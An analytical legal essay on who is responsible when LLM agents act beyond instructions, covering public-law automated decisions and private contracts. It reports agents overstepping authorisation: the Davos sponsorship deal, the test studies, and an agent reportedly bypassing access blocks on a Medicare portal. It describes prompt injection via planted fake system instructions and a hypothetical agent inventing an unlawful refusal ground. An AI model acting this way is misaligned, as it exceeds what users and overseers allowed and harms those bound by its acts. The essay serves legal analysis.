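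Nina's clerk is in much the same position as a bank that follows the score, but the model and the clerk belong to the same authority. That authority can be made to explain both, so the Court's worry about a gap in protection has less force. The test is still how strongly the output influences the result, whether one organisation or two are involved, so the recommendation would probably count as an automated decision.

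This could leave a German authority worse off than if it had no clerk. Article 22 would require a law authorising the automated decision, but the authority had relied on the clerk's click to argue that it did not need one.

Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer cite a commentator who thinks the SCHUFA test may weaken legal protection, because it is fairly easy to establish whether a person took part but hard to prove how much influence that person had. The criticism is reasonable, since even a clerk who follows 98 per cent of recommendations may be checking them carefully and finding that most are right. A better test would be to include some recommendations known to be wrong. If the clerk catches only 4 out of 50, the clerk's approval is a weak check. Nina could not run such a test herself, so she would need a court willing to order the authority to produce evidence about its clerks.

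### What the limits cost

The main objection to such limits is that they prevent useful automation. German authorities have made little use of fully automated acts, partly because the law is restrictive. The few examples include vehicle registration and notices for the broadcasting fee. The provision for the fee notices, *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* (Gesetze Bayern), repeats the ban on automating discretionary decisions.

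Drone registration shows how a minor detail in a regulation can prevent automation. A proposal recorded by the Bundestag would have let the federal aviation office automatically register drone operators and send them fee notices. But the fee regulation set a range instead of a fixed amount, so someone had to use discretion, and the office could not yet automate the notices.

The delay can also hurt the people the limits are meant to help. Nina might wait six weeks for a tired official who rejects most hardship claims out of habit, when a model could have read her letter properly in a minute.

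Most of the savings from automation come from simple cases, which the legal limits allow computers to decide. Suppose an authority receives 200,000 ordinary claims a year, which take ten minutes each, and 6,000 hardship claims, which take half an hour each. Automating the ordinary claims saves about 33,000 hours of work. Having officials decide the hardship claims takes 3,000 hours, or roughly two full-time posts. The Finnish Legal Register Centre presents automation as a way to free staff for cases that need individual consideration.

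Legislatures can also remove obstacles that serve no purpose. A fixed fee would solve the drone problem. Where a whole field needs different rules, parliament can pass a special law. In 2026 the German government proposed one on AI in migration administration (*Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Migrationsverwaltung*).

The objection is strongest for decisions in the applicant's favour, where a mistake costs the public only a little money. For hardship claims, a legislature could adopt the approach of Finnish Customs, which resembles Australia's practice with student visas. A model could grant clear cases, and an official would decide the rest. Applicants would soon learn what kind of letter succeeds and could have their own LLMs write it, so the authority would need to check some grants at random, as German tax offices do with returns.

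## Where the rules fail when no one specified the act

Most of these rules require something from a person before they give a machine's act legal effect, undo it or make anyone liable for it.

| Rule | What it needs from a person | Who answers for the act |
|---|---|---|
| UETA, sections 9 and 14 | Use: someone set the program running | The user |
| Quoine, majority | Knowledge: to undo a deal, a programmer who foresaw the other side's mistake | The party that ran the program |
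| Moffatt | Carelessness about what the chatbot told customers | The company |
| UN Model Law, article 7 | Use of the system for that purpose | The user |
| UN Model Law, article 8 | Expectation: what the user could have expected, and what the other side should have known about that | The user, unless the action was unexpected and the other side should have known |
| Amazon v Perplexity | A person who enters the computer | The user, if the messages pass through the user's computer |
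| Pintarich, majority | A mental process: an official reached a conclusion | Nobody, because there is no decision |
| Australian deeming provisions | An arrangement to use the program, and control over it | The agency or minister |
| Rogers and Shaw | Authorisation: officers set the criteria | HMRC |
| Section 103, after Marano | Nothing, if the notice is HMRC's own | HMRC |
| Section 6751(b) of the US tax code | A supervisor's approval, unless software calculated the penalty automatically | The IRS |
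| *U.S. Telecom* | A choice by the agency or its subordinates | The agency |
| German section 35a | An official, wherever the law leaves discretion | The authority |
| French and Finnish law | A rule that people at the authority set beforehand | The authority |

Rules that require only that someone used the software apply to an LLM agent with little difficulty, because somebody set it running. Most of the other rules require a person to have thought about the act, or at least about acts of that kind, and when no one specified the act, there may be no such person.

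### Agents that go beyond their instructions

In March 2026, the *New York Times* reported that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and accepted a sponsorship deal for 24,000 Swiss francs (roughly $31,000), as Yao (2026) recounts in *Acting with AI*. Heyneman said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

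Desai and Riedl, who think good engineering can contain most of the danger, cite two smaller cases. In one, a newspaper columnist's agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs. In the other, Anthropic let its model run a small shop as an experiment, and people talked the model into selling at a loss.

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how often agents exceed their instructions. They collected 44 documented cases of agents doing so and expanded them into 286 test tasks. In one, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult an online forum. The agent may read the forum, but the user has not authorised it to post there. The researchers ran every task with each combination of four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three kinds of surrounding software. Agents went outside their authorisation in 19.2 per cent of the 6,864 runs.

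That figure does not estimate how often agents take forbidden actions on everyday errands, because the tasks were based on known failures and the researchers deliberately left the forbidden action possible. The problem is not confined to one product, since every combination of model and software produced such acts. Making the models reason for longer barely changed the overall rate. Agents that consulted the user before finishing took forbidden actions less often (14.0 per cent against 21.6), although this does not prove that asking was the cause.

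Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had agents using nine models bargain with each other, taking turns as buyer and seller of 50 products, including cars, electronics and property. The buyer's agent received a budget and an instruction to reject any price above it. The researchers tried five budgets for each product, from 20 per cent above the retail price to 20 per cent below the wholesale cost, and allowed up to 30 rounds of bargaining.

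Buyers exceeded their budgets at rates from 0.36 per cent for GPT-4o-mini to 11.76 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The strongest negotiator, o3, had a rate of 2.73 per cent. All the violations occurred when the budget was below the retail price. With a larger budget, some weaker models told the seller how much they could spend and then paid more than the list price.

Newer models follow explicit limits better. In *Business Arena* (2026), a simulated marketplace that fines agents for trading without required approvals, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 committed no penalised violations and GPT-5.6 Sol almost none. MiniMax M2.5 averaged 22.7 violations. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, however, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authorisation in 10.5 per cent of runs even in its best configuration. The tests are too different to compare closely, but the results probably differ because a stated rule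 is easier to follow than an unstated one. Users often leave things unstated because they assume the agent will ask. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) reports that purchasing agents commit too readily on weak grounds, and cites another study in which users preferred to be asked even when they had set explicit rules.

Despite these problems, Walmart already uses LLM agents to negotiate minor contracts with thousands of suppliers, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026).

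Agents can also exceed a task that involves no purchase. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines reportedly bypassed repeated access blocks and entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics portal. Australian officials said it also wrote files to an internal server, according to the AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page. Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the government disclosed the incident that September, which drew criticism from the prime minister. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and explained that the unauthorised access had happened during internal training and evaluation. OpenAI had built the agent and was running it, so it was clear whose agent it was.

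### A three-year contract that nobody mentioned

Suppose a small architecture firm pays £310 a month for its phones and can cancel at any time. It tells its purchasing agent to find a cheaper service for under £300 a month. The agent accepts an offer of £240 a month with a three-year minimum term, committing the firm to £8,640. Nobody at the firm had mentioned a minimum term. Four months later the firm wants to close its office, and the phone company demands the remaining 32 payments, or £7,680.

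Under UETA or article 7 of the Model Law, the acceptance is attributable to the firm, which set the agent to work for this purpose. The phone company had no reason to think anything was wrong, since many customers willingly sign three-year contracts. The firm will probably have to pay under any of the private-law rules in the table.

That result is defensible, but a court applying the rules would reach it without finding out much about what happened. Suppose the phone company also uses an LLM agent, instructed to maximise long-term revenue. During the conversation, its agent generates a note that the buyer's agent is not comparing contract terms, and it replaces a monthly offer with the three-year one. If a human salesperson had done this, a court could ask what the salesperson knew and why they changed the offer. Under the programmer-knowledge test from Quoine, the court would have nobody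 to examine, because no programmer on either side had considered contract length.

The firm's own state of mind is just as hard to identify. A mistake is normally a false belief, but nobody at the firm believed the new contract would be monthly, because the subject had not come up. The firm could argue that it had assumed the new contract would be like the old one, much as the customers in Quoine assumed the exchange would keep working. But the majority in that case held that such an assumption was not a mistake about a term of the contract.

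*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) suggests that intention might "migrate upstream", so that courts would look for it in the instructions people gave their agents. The article does not claim to have solved the problem. The firm's instruction would be good evidence about price and might suggest that the firm cared mainly about saving money, but it contains nothing about how long the firm was willing to commit itself. The phone company also never saw the instruction, so under the objective test it could hardly change what the company was entitled to understand.

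Article 8's reasonable-expectation test can be applied without identifying a programmer, but it requires some idea of what the firm could have expected. The agent's past behaviour is a poor guide because the supplier may change the underlying model. Zhang and colleagues found that agents using the same surrounding software and the same high reasoning effort exceeded their authorisation in 10.5 per cent of runs with GPT-5.6 Sol and 26.6 per cent with GLM 5.3. Switching from the first model to the second could therefore make such acts much more common, even if the firm's instructions stayed the same.

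The firm's contract may also depend on which seller answered first. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market in which AI agents bought from restaurants and contractors, buyers' agents chose the first proposal they received between 60 and 100 per cent of the time. If a phone company with monthly contracts had replied a second sooner, the firm might have had no minimum term. A seller could exploit this bias by answering every request instantly with its least flexible plan. A court might struggle to call the result a mistake, because the agent accepted exactly the offer it received.

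A court can still ask what is usual in the trade. This helps with an order for 40,000 brackets, which no small workshop needs, but it works against the architecture firm, because three-year phone contracts are ordinary. The term was unexpected only given what the firm wanted, and the firm had not told anyone what that was.

### Instructions planted by a third party

A stranger may also have shaped the act by writing text for the agent to find. *Magentic Marketplace* describes an experiment in which some businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. One version included a fake system instruction that customers' agents must always select the business. Another claimed that the authorities were investigating the business's competitors. These tactics often led GPT-4o and two smaller open models to send all their payments to the manipulative business, but Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost completely.

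The legal effect depends heavily on who planted the text. If an employee of the phone company hid an instruction on its website for agents to choose the three-year plan, the programmer-knowledge test can be applied again, because somebody foresaw the error and meant to profit from it. The firm would also have a good case under article 8, and probably one for fraud.

If a comparison site planted the instruction to earn commission without the phone company's knowledge, the phone company has an honest claim to its money. UETA does not settle whether an acceptance prompted by a stranger's instruction counts as the firm's act. Article 8 covers interference by third parties but would not help the firm against a phone company with no reason to suspect that interference. The firm would have to pursue the comparison site. A signed mandate would not have helped if the purchase was within its limits.

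Some manipulation looks like ordinary advertising. Fake awards and invented customer reviews also won business from the weaker models. A fake system instruction has no legitimate purpose, but human customers have always had to deal with boasts like "best restaurant in town". Courts would need to decide how far a seller may tailor its boasts to software it knows is easily misled.

A rule that excused users only when an attacker had planted instructions would still hold them to many acts they never wanted. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents exceeded their authorisation more often under ordinary pressures (23.5 per cent of runs) than under planted instructions (17.6 per cent). It would also be difficult to prove that a planted instruction caused the act. A log can show that the agent read a hidden instruction before accepting the three-year plan, but the agent might have accepted the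 plan anyway because it was cheap.

### Several parties and the reward for controlling less

Even without an attacker, several parties shaped the phone contract. A developer trained the model to complete tasks. A software company built the purchasing agent and may have given it a standing instruction to favour low monthly prices. The architecture firm wrote one vague sentence, and the phone company designed the offer. None of them chose a three-year commitment for this firm. Kolt calls this the "many hands problem", a term scholars first used about public officials and later applied to computing.

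Yao argues that tort law, which deals with civil wrongs such as negligence, already has ways to divide responsibility among several people, but that courts need a method for working out who contributed what. Yao proposes using the record of the interaction to find where the agent departed from the task the user had authorised. In the Davos case, the important question would be whether the sponsorship was part of a plan the user shared or a route the agent chose and never presented to him.

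In the phone contract case, this approach would quickly show that the agent never presented the three-year term to the firm. It would be less useful for separating the effect of the developer's training from that of the software company's instruction, since both affected the same output. It would also only divide the loss among those who might have caused it, without settling whether the contract bound the firm.

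Courts often look for whoever had control, but Kolt sees a serious problem with this when someone seeks compensation for harm. In agency law, a principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends partly on how much the principal controls the agent's conduct. Kolt quotes Matthew Oliver's warning that this would let people escape liability by not controlling their software. A company that wrote detailed rules and reviewed transactions would then be in a worse legal position than one that gave its agent a credit card and didn't supervise it.

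Several rules in the table create a similar incentive. A trader who gives vague instructions leaves no programmer's plan for a court to find under Quoine. The Ninth Circuit's ruling favoured Perplexity partly because Perplexity's servers did not contact Amazon directly, so a provider that did more of the work itself would face more risk. An American tax penalty can be imposed without a supervisor's approval if no examiner handles the file.

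Other public-law rules work the opposite way. Australia's deeming provisions apply only to programs under the agency's or minister's control, so an agency that gave up control could lose the power to decide by machine. Finland requires people at the authority to write the rules. Legislators there made control a condition of using the software, which is better than making it a reason to pay.

Kolt would instead allocate liability according to each party's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to remedy it. A firm that could have limited contract length but didn't would then gain nothing from its neglect. This is a sensible way to divide losses afterwards, but it is less suitable for deciding who is party to a contract, because a seller cannot assess the safety tests and finances of three strangers before accepting an order for phones.

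### What strict attribution settles

Private law may not need to solve these problems, because a court could treat everything an agent does as the act of the person who put it to work, regardless of what anyone programmed or expected. That person chose to use the agent and can set spending limits or buy insurance. Users would also gain much less by controlling their agents less, since vague instructions would bind them as firmly as precise ones.

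Many of the authorities already lean toward this result. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which discusses Indian law and other legal systems, expects courts to treat an AI system as the deployer's instrument and hold the deployer to what the system does. Some businesses accept this result without a lawsuit. Desai and Riedl mention the head of an online company who honoured the wrong prices its AI tools had quoted to some customers.

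Strict attribution settles whom the phone company may treat as its customer, without an argument about whether the developer, the software supplier or the firm caused the acceptance. This is a good default rule for a business that deploys its own agent. It is less clear for a consumer who uses a shopping app, because the app's provider deployed the agent and the consumer only gave it a task. A rule that holds "the deployer or user" responsible does not settle which of them is responsible.

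After a court attributes the order for 40,000 brackets to the furniture maker, it must still decide whether a seller who recognised the mistake can enforce the order. A legislature could abolish the mistake defence for automated deals. This would give firms a strong reason to install limits on their agents, but sellers could keep the profits from errors they had noticed, and confusing other people's agents would become profitable. Any softer rule would require courts to decide what somebody knew or should have known, which brings back the difficulties that strict attribution was meant to avoid.

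Fraud also depends on a state of mind. Suppose a machinery dealer's agent tells a buyer that a lathe has had one owner when it has had four. The dealer is responsible for the statement, so the buyer may have a claim like Moffatt's for careless misrepresentation. But fraud generally requires someone who knew that the statement was false or did not care whether it was true, and no employee knew that the agent had made it. This matters because a seller can often limit its liability for carelessness by contract, but not for fraud. Attributing the statement to the dealer does not by itself establish an intention to deceive, though a court could ascribe one to the dealer, as Ayres and Balkin suggest.

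Courts may also return to the question of scope by analogy with employment law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 1978 decision of India's Supreme Court in which an employee's fraud fell outside the course of employment. By analogy, a court would ask whether an AI agent's act was within its "configured scope". For the architecture firm, the question would again be whether an instruction about price also allowed a three-year commitment.

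The firm might accept that it owes the phone company £7,680 and try to recover the money from whoever built the agent. Strict attribution doesn't determine whether that claim would succeed. The product's terms probably make the user responsible for its purchases, though the Future of Privacy Forum notes suggestions that courts might refuse to enforce terms that shift all responsibility to users if they find those terms grossly unfair. Without a contract claim, the firm might sue in negligence, but common-law courts are often reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses.

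It would also have to prove that the developer or the software company was careless. American agency law limits a negligent principal's liability to foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits agents that behave so unpredictably. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) answers that only the kind of harm must be foreseeable, not the exact way it happens. It argues that published incidents have already put deployers on notice that agents sometimes exceed their instructions.

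This argument is convincing within limits, but it can hurt the user as well as help them. If everyone should expect agents to do unexpected things, both the developer and the firm should have guarded against an unwanted three-year contract. The firm would also find it harder to argue under article 8 that it could not reasonably have expected what its agent did. As Yao observes, foreseeability this general can establish that somebody owed a duty of care, but not how to divide the fault among several parties.

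Many users will never reach a court. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a buyer that lets its agent spend up to $20,000 on server hardware, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during the negotiations. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The report treats this as an unauthorised deal, but says that the buyer's practical remedy is the online marketplace's dispute process. It recommends that the agent confirm the final deal with the buyer and that the marketplace consider a cooling-off period, either of which would also have protected the architecture firm.

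Blycha and colleagues consider strict liability for deployers an open question. They worry that it would discourage companies from using agents if they had no practical way to manage or insure the risk. Courts are now also considering the duties of developers. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks involving its models and agents, claiming that it had knowingly developed and tested powerful models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The case concerns public safety, so a win for California might do little for someone whose agent bought the wrong phone contract.

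### A refusal on a ground found in no rule

Suppose a statute entitles tenants to a rent allowance if their income is below a limit and their rent exceeds 40 per cent of their income. There are no other conditions, and the authority has no discretion. The authority tells an LLM agent to decide claims under the scheme and to protect public funds. Samira meets both conditions, but the agent refuses her claim because her bank statements show regular transfers to her mother, which it treats as a sign that she can afford her rent.

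Most of the public-law rules in the table concern other subjects, such as tax. If the same rules applied to the rent allowance, they would give different answers about whether the authority has refused Samira at all:

| Rule | Has the authority refused her? | Why the refusal would not be lawful |
|---|---|---|
| Pintarich, majority | No, because no official reached a conclusion | There is no refusal, and her claim is still undecided |
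| A deeming provision | Yes, if the authority controls the agent | The statute contains no such ground |
| Rogers and Shaw | Doubtful, because no officer set this criterion | No officer authorised it, and the statute contains no such ground |
| German section 35a | Yes, until someone challenges it | She meets the conditions, so the authority must pay |
| French and Finnish law | Yes | Nobody defined this criterion beforehand, and the statute contains no such ground |

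Authorisation by an officer worked in Rogers and Shaw because HMRC's officers had written the criteria and the computer applied them. Here the officers wrote only a goal. They authorised the agent to decide claims, but nobody at the authority considered whether supporting a parent should count against a tenant. If anyone had proposed that rule, a lawyer would probably have stopped it.

The rule against subdelegation does not fit well either. In *U.S. Telecom*, the FCC had let state commissions make choices that Congress gave to the FCC. Samira's authority did not ask the model's developer to choose grounds for refusal, and the developer may never have heard of the rent allowance. The new ground came from a general instruction, Samira's bank statements and patterns in the training data. A third party could also have planted it. If her landlord wanted her to leave, he could hide an instruction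 in the rent certificate he supplied, telling the model to refuse her claim, and so influence how a public power was used although nobody had delegated it to him.

Checking a sample of 200 cases, as HMRC's officers did, might not reveal the problem. Suppose the authority decides 200,000 claims a year and the agent uses the family-transfers ground in one in every thousand, wrongly refusing 200 people. A random sample of 200 claims would contain no such case about 82 per cent of the time (0.999 to the power of 200). Even if the sample did contain one, the officers could find it hard to spot if the refusal letter mentioned only the claimant's "available resources".

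Attribution would not make the refusal lawful. If the legislature added a sentence treating everything the agent does as the authority's own act, that would supply the missing decision-maker, and Samira would know who refused her and whom to sue. But even the authority's most senior official could not lawfully have refused her for sending money to her mother, because the statute sets only two conditions and the new sentence would not add a third.

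The architecture firm, by contrast, could have signed a three-year phone contract for any reason, including a bad one. Once the acceptance counts as the firm's act, nobody needs to ask whether the firm had the power to make it. An authority has only the powers its statute gives it, and it must use them for the purposes and on the grounds the statute allows. In the humanities grants case, Judge McMahon attributed ChatGPT's classifications to the government, which helped the grant holders prove that it had discriminated against them.

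A legislature could go further and let the agent refuse a claim on any ground it found relevant. Samira's refusal might then be within the statute. But the legislature would no longer decide who is entitled to the allowance, and tenants could not find out beforehand what would count against them. In the United States, such a statute might also lack the intelligible principle that the Constitution requires. French law would still require the administration to define the criteria in advance if the agent was to decide alone.

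The remedies differ too. If an agent breaks a contract, its user can usually end the matter by paying damages. Samira needs the allowance, and a court that sets aside the refusal will normally send her claim back for a new decision. Unless an official takes over the claim, the same agent may read the same bank statements under the same instruction and refuse her again.
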